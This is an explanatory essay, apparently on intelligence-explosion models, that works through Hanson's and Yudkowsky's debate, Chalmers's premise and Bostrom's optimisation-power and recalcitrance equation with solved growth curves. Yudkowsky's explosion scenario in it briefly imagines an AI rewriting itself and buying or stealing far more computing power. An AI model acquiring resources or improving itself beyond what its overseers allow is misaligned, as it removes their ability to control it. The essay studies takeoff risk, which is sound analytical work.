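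A disagreement about method lay behind all this. Hanson thought it was much too easy to invent new concepts, and wanted people to forecast with ones that economists had already tested on past growth. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. He also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the optimiser matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised the growth rate much more than farming or industry did, but he found that the three jumps were about the same size.

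Yudkowsky answered that population and output were poor measures of how fast designs were improving. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20 per cent better and burns 10 per cent more energy can replace the old kind while the total number of wolves falls. He also asked which tested concepts anyone could have used to predict the arrival of humans, and Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence. Hanson offered his own model of growth with machine intelligence as an example of the right approach. It had a single quantity for all labour, and Yudkowsky complained that it left out minds that think faster than people.

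Economists had checked their models against data, but all of it came from economies run by human brains at their usual speed, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the brains change. Yudkowsky's model covered that change, but by his own account it gave only loose, qualitative conclusions, which made it hard to test against history.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out his own version of Good's argument, with the explicit premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's wording from 2012, in which an increase in the intelligence of some class of systems brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

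Suppose a machine's intelligence is 100 on some scale and each machine can design one 10 per cent better than itself. The series goes 100, 110, 121, 133 and passes 200 at the eighth new machine. If each percentage gain is instead half the one before (10, then 5, then 2.5), the machines keep improving for ever but never reach 122.

So the premise has to hold generation after generation. Better designs may be harder to find, and if so, the designers' abilities have to rise fast enough to make up for it. The extra intelligence also has to be useful for designing minds. Hanson had argued similarly in the debate that a machine able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully. The premise also needs a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" means something, which an IQ score doesn't provide.

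Even if all that is true, the premise does not determine how fast intelligence will grow, because it leaves out how long each machine takes to design. If every new machine takes a year, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a year. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the eighth arrives after 255 years.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, describes a case where the premise fails. Chess programs that try out huge numbers of moves need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in playing strength. If designing machines is like that, the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, and growth is barely faster than linear. Between year 100 and year 1,000, intelligence would rise about fifteenfold, compared with tenfold for linear growth.

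Nobody knows whether designing machines is like chess in this respect, and even chess may not always be like that. During the 2008 debate, one reader observed that people's chess rankings seem to rise in step with the time they spend studying. Yudkowsky thought this was because people learn the patterns of the game instead of searching through raw moves. If he was right, returns depend on how the designer works as well as on how hard the problem is.

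### A chain reaction that grows or dies out

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment. A system can use some of its mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more. The returns on cognitive reinvestment are the extra mental work it gains.

He compared this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's team reached a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

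For an AI, k would be how much further improvement each improvement leads to. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is run on its own code. It makes itself 20 per cent faster, then uses the time saved to find another 4 per cent, then another 0.8. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2 and the total gain never exceeds 25 per cent.

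A k below 1 can still matter a great deal if people keep working on the AI. At 0.5, every improvement they make counts double, at 0.9 it counts ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred times. Similarly, each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod a little further out of the pile, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until the last pull sent it climbing without limit. An AI could likewise multiply its engineers' efforts by more and more over several years before it could sustain its own improvement, rather than either stalling or taking off at once.

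Yudkowsky described three possible futures:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain costs exponentially more work. If returns go as the base-ten logarithm, 1,000 units of work earn 3 units, and reinvesting those raises the return only to 3.0013. Most AIs wouldn't be worth building.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
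- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing power, without having to wait for new chip factories.

How quickly the returns come matters as much as k. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out after a delay, and the reaction couldn't keep going without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. So two AIs could have the same k but improve at very different speeds, if one could rewrite its software overnight and the other had to wait years for better chips.

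Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing from the analogy, and there are obvious differences. Every split uranium atom is much like the last, but an AI has to find a new improvement each time. An AI may also find ways round an obstacle, which uranium can't do when a control rod slows the reaction.

### Evidence from brain evolution

The closest thing Yudkowsky had to data on these returns was the evolution of the brain. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people can do vastly more with it. If selection pressure was roughly constant throughout, the same effort kept producing gains at least as large as before, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance hadn't risen much by the time evolution reached human intelligence.

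The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that natural selection was equally strong throughout. A commenter in the discussion thread *seq rerun ai go foom* suggested that it might have grown stronger over time, and Yudkowsky himself had allowed that selection for brain genes may have strengthened in our ancestors. Stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as brains became harder to improve, just as a project can keep up its pace on harder work by hiring more engineers. Yudkowsky answered that selection hadn't become anything like a thousand times stronger, which rules out an enormous rise in difficulty but not a tenfold one.

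Brain size is a poor guide too. Hanson said that a fourfold difference in size between humans and chimpanzees was far from enough to show that returns hadn't diminished. In *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 work, Yudkowsky wrote that the growth of the brain suggests extra brain tissue was becoming more useful for survival and reproduction, presumably because the wiring had improved, but doesn't directly show how intelligence increases with size. People also owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to skills that earlier generations passed on through language and writing.

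There is also a selection effect. Only a species whose brain had evolved this far could ask the question, so we would find that our own lineage had reached this point even if almost every other lineage had stalled.

Finally, the evidence from brain evolution stops at the human level. Yudkowsky saw no reason for returns to collapse at that point, since the human brain has many visible flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Brain evolution is decent evidence against a severe fizzle below human level, but it doesn't show whether a combustion or an explosion would follow.

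### What Bostrom took over

Yudkowsky presented his 2013 report as an open problem and asked for models of returns precise enough that historical evidence could contradict them. Bostrom's book, published a year later, used a simpler scheme. Its optimisation power is much the same as Yudkowsky's resources and efficiency combined. Its recalcitrance is roughly the inverse of Yudkowsky's slope, since a system is easy to improve when many good improvements are within reach.

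Bostrom also kept the idea of feedback, in which a system's own work adds to the effort of improving it. In note 22 to his fourth chapter, he credited Yudkowsky with a similar growth example. Yudkowsky had also raised the idea of an overhang in the 2008 debate, describing it as a big bucket of resources behind a locked door.

Bostrom's equation allows for outcomes between stalling and exploding. Its numerator includes outside effort as well as the system's own, and a self-improving system's progress can speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on how fast recalcitrance rises compared with that effort.

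## 2014: how Bostrom defined optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, divided optimisation power into three parts according to who supplies it (p. 75):

> Optimisation power = effort by the system + effort by the project + effort by the rest of the world

Bostrom's example is a "seed AI", a machine that starts with very limited abilities and helps to improve itself. Its programmers work on it directly, university researchers publish methods the programmers can use, and the chip industry makes the computers faster.

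The world's part includes only outside work that reaches this system. In note 19 (p. 274), Bostrom imagined a project that works in complete isolation. The world's part is then about zero. The project's computers, its scientific concepts and the education of its staff all came from outside, but they count as its starting endowment, and nobody outside is adding to them now.

This means that a small project can contribute more to its own system than everyone else combined. Suppose a company has 200 engineers working on its system, and 10,000 equally good engineers work on AI elsewhere. If only 1 per cent of the outsiders' work helps the company's system, they contribute as much as 100 engineers would, half of what the company contributes. Bostrom thought most projects have only a small fraction of the world's relevant research ability. The Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction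 of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, was an exception.

### The two phases and the crossover

Bostrom expected the total effort to rise during takeoff, in two phases (p. 74). The first phase begins when the system reaches the human baseline. People still supply most of the effort. As the system shows promise, researchers work harder, and the project hires more of them and buys more computers. The increase in effort could be especially large if the system's success surprises the world, though some of the new effort would go into rival projects. In note 21 he added the condition that people don't already know the system is so hard to improve that they give up or try something else.

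It is unclear how much extra funding speeds up research. *Superintelligence 6* includes a quick check on renewable energy, which governments funded much more generously for a time after the 1979 oil crisis. Funding had surprisingly little relation to several measures of technical progress, some of which were almost straight lines. This evidence is weak because it comes from a brief look at one field, and research can take years to produce results. But it suggests that a sudden increase in funding for a promising technology may not speed it up much.

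The second phase begins if the system comes to supply most of the effort itself:

> Effort by the system > effort by the project + effort by the rest of the world

Bostrom wanted the condition for the crossover to hold "across all significant dimensions of improvement" (p. 75), so a machine that wrote all its own software but still depended on people for better chips might not qualify. A machine that designs its own successor counts as improving itself. He didn't expect the crossover to be sharp, since the system might gradually outperform the outside researchers at one development task after another (note 1, p. 273).

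After the crossover, further gains in the system's ability add a lot to the total effort. Suppose that outside effort stays at 100 engineers and that the system becomes 10 per cent better at design work:

| System's effort, in engineers | Total effort | Rise in total effort from a 10% better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 200 | 5% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 9% |

The feedback is there from the beginning and gets stronger as the system's share grows. Nothing special happens at exactly half.

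The ability a system needs to reach the crossover depends on how much work everyone else is doing. A system that does the work of 50 engineers has passed the crossover in an isolated project with 20 engineers, but not in one with 500. Yet the larger project has the equivalent of 550 engineers and the smaller one only 70, so if recalcitrance is equal, the larger project is improving its system almost eight times as fast. When outside effort grows in the first phase, it speeds up progress but also raises the level of ability needed to reach the crossover.

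*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they would save only 0.05 per cent of that time. Google would need to supply most of what its staff rely on, perhaps by organising their thoughts and driving their cars, before a 10 per cent improvement in its products could make those staff nearly 10 per cent more productive.

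### How recalcitrance rises and falls

People usually make the easiest improvements first, so recalcitrance often rises as a system gets better (p. 66). But some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom compared this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy to find, the middle is harder, and the last part is easy again because each piece has few places left to go.

Suppose you work equally hard throughout a jigsaw and fit 60 pieces in the first hour, 20 in the fifth and 90 in the last. Recalcitrance starts at one minute per piece, rises to three minutes and ends at 40 seconds. If you had assumed that the fifth hour's pace would continue, you would have badly overestimated how long the rest would take.

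Bostrom called it a "very unsafe assumption" that getting from human to superhuman ability must be harder than getting to human ability in the first place (p. 68). One of his examples was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it as software. Making the first emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines and new ways to interpret the images. To improve it, programmers could just change the software, for instance by adding neurons to one area of the cortex to see what happens. Recalcitrance might therefore fall sharply as soon as the first emulation worked, and then rise again once programmers had made the obvious improvements.

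Politics could also affect recalcitrance (p. 69). Emulations or their human supporters might win a minimum wage for emulated workers, or limits on copying them, and either would make progress harder. Competition might instead lead people to drop such restraints.

### Why people and organisations are harder to improve

Bostrom thought ways of raising intelligence without advanced machines had fairly high recalcitrance (pp. 66–67). Better food helps a lot where people have severe deficiencies, but most of those had already been eliminated except in the poorest countries. "Only girth is gained by increasing an already adequate diet," he wrote. He thought education probably had diminishing returns by then too, although many talented people still lacked good schooling.

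Improving the brain with drugs and genetics might get easier before it gets harder. Scientists knew too little about the healthy brain to improve it reliably, so there might be easy gains once they knew more and made a serious effort. Selective breeding takes many generations, but cheap genetic tests would let parents choose among embryos. Once parents had used the best existing gene variants, scientists would have to invent new ones, which would be harder. Every child would still need years to grow up, which counts strongly against a fast or moderate takeoff by this route.

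Bostrom thought implants that connect the brain to a computer would be very hard to develop. If they ever became easy, most of the system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer, so further progress would be about as difficult as improving an AI. People already put a vast amount of effort into improving organisations for small gains, and some of that effort only keeps organisations from getting worse as circumstances change. Organisations can also work only as fast as the people in them.

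The time that children take to grow up doesn't fit the equation well. Dividing effort by recalcitrance implies that doubling the effort doubles the speed, but no amount of effort will raise a child in half the time. Just before giving the equation, Bostrom claimed more loosely that the rate of improvement increases with both optimisation power and the system's responsiveness (p. 65). This allows for cases where extra effort helps only a little. The exact ratio is a simplification, and Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative".

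### Algorithms, content and hardware

Once a machine reaches human level, a project can improve its algorithms, content or hardware. Overall recalcitrance can be low if just one of these is easy to improve (p. 70). Bostrom paid special attention to overhangs, where the means of improvement already exist and the system can quickly use them.

Algorithms are the system's basic methods of learning and reasoning. Bostrom thought it was hard to predict how difficult they would be to improve, but he could imagine cases where it would be very easy. For example, programmers might have everything they need except one key insight. Once somebody has that insight, the AI might go straight from below human level to far above it (p. 69).

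He also imagined an AI with two subsystems, one with specialised methods for particular problems and one that reasons about anything. The AI uses whichever gives the better answer. Suppose that the specialised part always scores 50, while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 a month from a constant amount of work:

| Month | Specialised part | General part | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
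| 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 8 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

For four months the work seems to achieve nothing, so anyone who tests only the whole system will think its recalcitrance is extremely high. Then the system starts to improve by 10 a month, though nobody is working harder. The general part was equally easy to improve all along, and somebody who tested it separately could have seen the change coming. One reader commented under *Superintelligence 6* that this example is about mistaking low recalcitrance for high. The example doesn't give a reason to expect low recalcitrance.

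The same reader made this criticism of a point that Bostrom took from Yudkowsky (p. 70). People tend to see a huge gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, and to regard anything below the village idiot as dumb. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two humans are very close together. If an AI took 20 years to get from mouse to village idiot, and the gap from there to Einstein were a hundredth as large, it would cross that gap in about ten weeks at the same pace. This would look like a sudden leap even though recalcitrance hadn't changed. Passing Einstein is also only an early part of takeoff.

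An algorithm overhang would consist of better methods that somebody had already designed but the system wasn't yet using. Bostrom thought this less likely than an overhang of hardware or content, but he mentioned neural networks as a possible precedent (note 17, p. 274). When first invented, they needed too much computation to work well, so researchers put them aside until fast graphics chips made them practical.

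Content is what a system knows. Bostrom wrote about TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted information from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. He imagined a descendant that reads about as fast as TextRunner but understands as much as a ten-year-old child (p. 71). It would think faster and remember better than an adult but know much less, so its overall ability might be roughly human. Within a few weeks it could master everything in the Library of Congress, which would make it at least mildly superintelligent. Its algorithms wouldn't have to improve, though it would need enough memory to keep what it read.

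This depends on the system reaching human level before it has read, or could understand, most of what people have written. Bostrom stated that condition himself. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, doubted that such an easy source of improvement would still be unused by then.

Hardware is the most straightforward of the three. If you have software with human-level ability, you can run more copies of it on more computers, or run it faster on better ones. It is less clear that more computing power would let it think of things that people can't (p. 72).

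Extra copies are often less useful than extra speed. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's post on the previous chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact online. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom also noted that copies would have to coordinate to get the full benefit of their numbers (note 11, p. 273).

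How hard it is to get more hardware depends on how much the system already uses and how soon you want it (pp. 72–73). In the short term, twice the money buys about twice the computing power. A project whose AI runs on a single PC could run thousands of copies for a million dollars. If the AI needs a supercomputer that costs $100 million, a thousand copies would cost $100 billion. As digital minds spread, they might take up much of the world's computing capacity and drive up its price. Custom chips might give a one-off improvement of ten to a hundred times, but new factories and better chip technology normally take several years.

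A hardware overhang exists if, by the time somebody finishes the software, there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of it at great speed. This could be a huge advantage, but the project can use it only once. For example, a thousand copies working at a thousand times human speed would do as much work as a million people, if the copies were as clever as people and lost nothing to poor coordination. A million people would be an enormous research team but a tiny fraction of humanity. An overhang on this scale could get a system through the early part of takeoff, but the system would have to improve in other ways to complete the takeoff.

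### How resources become optimisation power

Optimisation power is design effort, so money and computers count only through the effort they support. A project that doubles its budget to pay for nicer offices may not change its optimisation power. Its optimisation power doubles if it doubles its number of engineers, provided the new ones are equally good and the engineers don't get in each other's way.

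Large groups do tend to get in each other's way. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported that important advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, according to four lists of advances. The reader blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists publish. Others thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easier discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and said that each experiment there had been much more complicated than the one before. (They also disagreed about whether such lists give recent work enough credit.)

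If the slowdown is due to poor organisation, the scientists are supplying less optimisation power than you would expect from their number. If it is because the easy discoveries have gone, recalcitrance has risen. You can't tell which is happening from the number of scientists and the rate of progress alone. Bostrom suggests that you could calculate recalcitrance from the effort and the rate of improvement (p. 66), but you would first need a measure of effort that takes account of its quality.

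Computing power is even more confusing because it appears on both sides of the division. On page 74, Bostrom included buying more of it among the ways in which optimisation power would rise. On pages 72 and 73, he treated it as an easy way to improve the system, which means that recalcitrance is low. Each of these makes sense, but you can't apply both to the same purchase. Suppose that a project makes one improvement a month, buys more computers, and then makes two a month:

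| How you count the new computers | Optimisation power | Recalcitrance | Improvements per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| As extra effort | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| As lower recalcitrance | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| As both | 20 | 5 | 4 |

The last row gives twice as much progress as the project actually made.

You can avoid counting a computer purchase twice by asking what the computer is for. If engineers use it to test designs, it adds to the project's effort. If the AI runs on it and becomes more capable, the purchase is an improvement to the AI. The better AI may then do more design work, which raises the system's part of the effort, but that is the feedback in the model rather than double counting. Bostrom gave no such rule. In note 23, on progress in computer chips, he counted the money invested in new factories as an input alongside the number of people working in the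 industry.

### Intelligence as both result and input

Once a system works on itself, its intelligence contributes to its own growth. After the crossover, Bostrom wrote, any increase in capability brings "a proportional increase" in the optimisation power applied to the system (p. 74). He illustrated this with a solved equation, assuming that the system supplies all the optimisation power and that this power equals its intelligence (p. 76).

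This is a strong assumption, since a system may have other things to do. If a company's AI spends 95 per cent of its time working for customers, it has 5 per cent left for improving itself. Raising that share to 50 per cent would increase the AI's contribution tenfold without making it more intelligent.

General intelligence may also rise faster or more slowly than skill at AI design. In note 20 (p. 274), Bostrom said that the most relevant ability is the system's skill at redesigning itself intelligently. If an AI gets twice as good at most tasks but only 10 per cent better at AI research, its contribution to its own improvement rises by about 10 per cent, and the feedback is much weaker than in the solved equation.

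The crossover could instead come before takeoff begins. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, one reader saw no particular reason why the first program that was good at improving algorithms should also be a complete AI that could act in the world. Such a program could be run on its own code even if it had no knowledge of anything else. It might then supply most of the effort that improves it while still far below the human baseline in general ability.

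The meaning of "proportional" is also unclear for some kinds of improvement. A system that thinks twice as fast can do twice as much design work in a week if it doesn't have to wait for experiments or new hardware. But, as *Superintelligence 5* points out, it isn't obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by a particular number.

### Bostrom's conclusion, and whether he has revised it

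Early in the chapter, Bostrom said takeoff would "likely be explosive" if it happened at all (p. 65). He thought the expected rise in effort made a fast or moderate takeoff a real possibility even if recalcitrance stayed constant or rose slightly around the human baseline (p. 74). An overhang or an easy improvement in algorithms could make recalcitrance fall, which would make takeoff even faster.

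Bostrom was more cautious by the end of the chapter (p. 77), and allowed for a slow takeoff because nobody knew how recalcitrance would change around human level. It was unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level machine. The first such machine might also come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers, at a time when computers had stopped getting rapidly cheaper, so the project could not easily multiply its hardware. He did not estimate how quickly effort would grow or when the crossover would come, so his view that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely was a judgement, not a calculation from the equation.

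In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when it would be best for people now alive to launch superintelligence. He didn't revise his view of how long takeoff would last, and he still worried about overhangs. He warned that if governments paused AI development while hardware and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended, which could be riskier than steady progress (p. 26).

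Bostrom also acknowledged that there may be no single moment when somebody launches superintelligence (note 7, p. 3). It might arrive through many small advances as people gradually adopt AI across the economy. He still used a single launch date in his models for simplicity, and thought the main considerations would also apply to a more gradual process.

Bostrom advised moving quickly towards AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and then being ready to slow down before deploying it fully. In many of his models, the best pause lasted a few months or a few years. He expected safety research to go especially fast at the start of such a pause, because researchers would have the real system to study, and then to slow down as they solved the easier problems.

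A pause like this would work only if people could keep the system from improving too far in the meantime. This is compatible with Bostrom's 2014 account, because he predicted that effort would rise during takeoff unless people deliberately prevented it (p. 74).

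## The growth curves in Bostrom's model, worked through

Bostrom solved his equation for two cases in a box near the end of chapter 4 (pp. 75–77). Recalcitrance stays constant in the first case and falls in the second.

### Constant recalcitrance

In the first case, the system supplies all the effort and spends all its intelligence on improving itself, so effort equals I. Recalcitrance is a constant, k:

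> dI/dt = I/k

A system that is twice as intelligent therefore improves twice as fast. This is exponential growth, and the solution is

> I = A e^(t/k)

where A is the intelligence at the start and e is about 2.718. The system doubles in 0.69k and grows a thousandfold in 6.9k.

An exponential takeoff can therefore be fast or slow, depending on k. Princeton CITP pointed out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially, yet nobody calls that a wealth explosion. Bostrom nevertheless used constant recalcitrance as his first illustration of "explosive growth".

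### Falling recalcitrance

The second case starts before the crossover, while people do nearly all the work of improving the system. Bostrom assumed that outside effort is constant at c and that the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the past rate for computer hardware and software combined.

This implies that recalcitrance is falling. If capability keeps doubling on schedule, a system that is twice as capable gains twice as much each month. The effort hasn't changed, so each unit of gain must take half as much of it. Recalcitrance is therefore 1/I:

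> dI/dt = c ÷ (1/I) = cI

Something that grows at a rate of c per month doubles every 0.693/c months (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). For a doubling time of 18 months, c is 0.693/18, or about 0.0385 per month. Here c is both the outside effort and the growth rate, because Bostrom chose units in which recalcitrance is exactly 1/I.

At the crossover the system does as much work as everyone else, so I = c and the total effort is 2c. From then on:

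> dI/dt = (c + I) ÷ (1/I) = (c + I)I

Bostrom gave the results without the working, which goes like this:

1. Put everything that contains I on one side: dI ÷ [I(c + I)] = dt.
2. Split the fraction in two: 1 ÷ [I(c + I)] = (1/c) × [1/I − 1/(c + I)].
3. Integrate, which means adding up all the small changes. This gives ln[I/(c + I)] = ct + a constant. At the crossover t = 0 and I = c, so the constant is ln ½.
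4. Undo the logarithm to get I/(c + I) = ½e^(ct), and solve for I.

> I = c e^(ct) ÷ (2 − e^(ct))

The term e^(ct) is 1 at the crossover and doubles every 18 months, so it reaches 2 at month 18. The denominator is then zero and the formula gives infinity.

| Gain since the crossover | Month |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 |
| 8 times | 14.9 |
| 16 times | 16.4 |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 |

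Bostrom gave 7.5 months for the first doubling and 17.9 months for the thousandfold gain (p. 76). The second figure is slightly low. The system reaches the thousandfold gain about 19 hours before the formula reaches infinity.

Bostrom left the system's own work out of the sum until the crossover, which makes growth jump from 3.9 to 7.7 per cent a month. The jump disappears if you count the system's work from the start. The same formula then applies both before and after the crossover, and the last three doublings before the crossover take 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months.

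The 18 months run from the crossover, but takeoff begins earlier, at the human baseline, and how much earlier depends on the amount of outside effort. Suppose that a system at the human baseline does the work of one researcher. If outside effort amounts to ten such researchers, the system needs 3.7 years to reach the crossover. If it amounts to a thousand, the system needs more than 13 years, and takeoff lasts about 15 years in all. (A hardware overhang could shorten this a lot.)

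### Changing only the recalcitrance curve

Comparing three systems that start from the same crossover shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Each supplies an effort of c, gets another c from outside and has a recalcitrance of 1/c, so all three are initially improving at 7.7 per cent a month. Outside effort then stays at c, and the systems differ only in how their recalcitrance changes as they improve.

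If it falls as 1/I, the result is Bostrom's second case.

If recalcitrance stays at 1/c, the equation is dI/dt = c(c + I), and the solution is I = c(2e^(ct) − 1). For a thousandfold gain, e^(ct) has to reach 500.5. It doubles every 18 months, so this takes just under nine doublings, or about 161 months.

If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, it equals I/c², and the equation is dI/dt = c²(c + I)/I. Write x for the gain since the crossover, so that x = I/c. Separating and integrating as before gives

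> x − 1 − ln[(1 + x)/2] = ct

At x = 1,000 the left-hand side is about 993. Dividing by 0.0385 gives about 25,800 months.

| Recalcitrance | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | 17.7 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 8.5 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | 206 years | 2,150 years |

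The slowest system takes only about twice as long as the fastest to reach its first doubling, but more than 1,400 times as long to reach a thousandfold gain.

With constant recalcitrance, the doubling time lengthens after the crossover, from 10.5 months back towards 18, because the fixed outside effort becomes a shrinking share of the total. With rising recalcitrance, the system's effort and the difficulty of the work increase at almost the same rate, so the system improves by nearly the same amount every month (linear growth, which Benthall also derived from a similar assumption).

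Bostrom ended the box with a weaker claim, that the feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make takeoff faster "than it would otherwise have been" (p. 77). This holds for all three curves. Here is how long the thousandfold gain takes if the system never works on itself and outside effort stays at c:

| Recalcitrance | Without the system's effort | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 15 years | 18 months |
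| Stays constant | 2,160 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1.1 million years | 2,150 years |

Feedback saves the most time when the work gets harder, but growth in that case is still far too slow to call an explosion. So the weaker claim doesn't establish the stronger one Bostrom made on the previous page, that strong self-improvement leads to explosive growth under a "fairly wide range" of recalcitrance curves.

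### How wide the range is

One way to test the stronger claim is to let recalcitrance follow any power of intelligence. Suppose that the system supplies all the effort, that I is 1 at the start, and that recalcitrance is k times I^p. Then

> dI/dt = I ÷ (k I^p) = I^(1 − p)/k

Dividing by I gives the percentage growth rate, which is I^(−p)/k. Everything depends on the sign of p:

- If p is negative, the work gets easier, the percentage rate keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic.
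- If p is zero, the rate stays the same and growth is exponential.
- If p is positive, the work gets harder and the rate keeps falling. At p = ½ intelligence grows with the square of time, at p = 1 growth is linear, and above 1 it is slower than linear.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that recent models of self-improving AI usually start from this same family of curves. The time needed to grow by a factor of M is k(M^p − 1)/p, or k ln M when p is zero. Each system in the next table starts at a pace that would double it in a year if sustained.

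| p | Recalcitrance after a thousandfold gain | First doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | A thousandth | 0.72 years | 1.4 years |
| −0.1 | Half | 0.97 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | Unchanged | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.1 | Double | 1.04 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1.2 years | 88 years |
| 1 | 1,000 times | 1.4 years | 1,440 years |

A slight rise in difficulty slows the system only a little. If the work becomes twice as hard between start and finish, the system takes 14 years instead of 10. This supports Bostrom's view that takeoff could be fast or moderate even if recalcitrance rose slightly. Larger increases slow the system much more, although a fast start can make up for them. If the years in the table were hours, the system with p = 1 would finish in two months.

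If "explosive" means that each doubling is quicker than the last, recalcitrance has to fall, not just stay constant. If it just means very fast, growth can also be explosive under some rising recalcitrance curves, provided that the system starts out fast enough. "Fairly wide range" is reasonable on the second reading, but the result then depends heavily on the starting pace, which Bostrom did not estimate.

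Real recalcitrance needn't follow a single power. For any curve, you can find the total time by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is recalcitrance divided by effort. Bostrom expected that recalcitrance might fall at first and rise later for brain emulations. If recalcitrance in his second case falls as 1/I until the system has improved a hundredfold, then rises in proportion to I, the thousandfold gain takes about 20 months instead of 18. The work is so easy by the hundredfold point that it can get ten times harder without causing much delay. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I until the system has improved tenfold, and only then falls as 1/I, the same gain takes 36 years. The total time therefore depends most on how recalcitrance changes soon after the crossover.

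This also makes early evidence hard to interpret. As Ord noted, once you allow for curves other than simple powers, you can't tell from a process's returns over any finite stretch whether it will eventually explode.

The value of p also depends on how you measure intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings (the standard scores for chess players) have risen roughly linearly. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period. Bostrom's solved cases avoid this problem by setting the system's effort equal to its intelligence, so one unit of intelligence is the amount that does one unit of design work. That gives p a definite meaning, but a test score can then stand in for I only if design work rises in proportion to the score.

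### The evidence for falling recalcitrance

Bostrom's only historical support for the 1/I curve was the 18-month doubling time. He inferred falling recalcitrance from it by assuming constant effort, but he conceded in note 23 (p. 274) that the chip industry's inputs had risen. Once you control for those inputs, Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, had therefore not delivered such rapid growth by itself. He suggested that an 18-month doubling time for performance per unit of input "may be more historically plausible" if you add advances in software.

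The concession matters because the growth of effort determines the recalcitrance curve. Suppose that capability doubled every 18 months before the crossover, but that effort was growing as well:

| Effort before the crossover | Recalcitrance | Thousandfold gain after the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls as 1/I | 18 months |
| Doubles every 3 years | Falls as 1/√I | 39 months |
| Doubles every 18 months | Stays constant | 13.5 years |
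| Doubles every 9 months | Rises in proportion to I | 2,150 years |

In the third row, for example, doubling the effort doubles the monthly gain, so the effort per unit of gain hasn't changed. Every row is compatible with the same record of progress.

Adding software helps Bostrom's case, but if inputs were still growing, recalcitrance doesn't fall quite as fast as 1/I. If hardware and software together doubled performance every year while inputs doubled every three years, performance per unit of input doubled every 18 months, as he suggested. In that time recalcitrance halved, but capability grew to 2.8 times its starting level. Economists later tried to estimate the exponent on I from research records.

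### Ceilings and delays

Bostrom wrote that both cases were "intended for illustration only" (p. 77). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, also treated the equations as a toy model in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its reply to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis had objected that Bostrom assumed intelligence was a potentially infinite quantity with a single value. MIRI answered that the single value was a simplification and that Bostrom had ruled out infinite intelligence.

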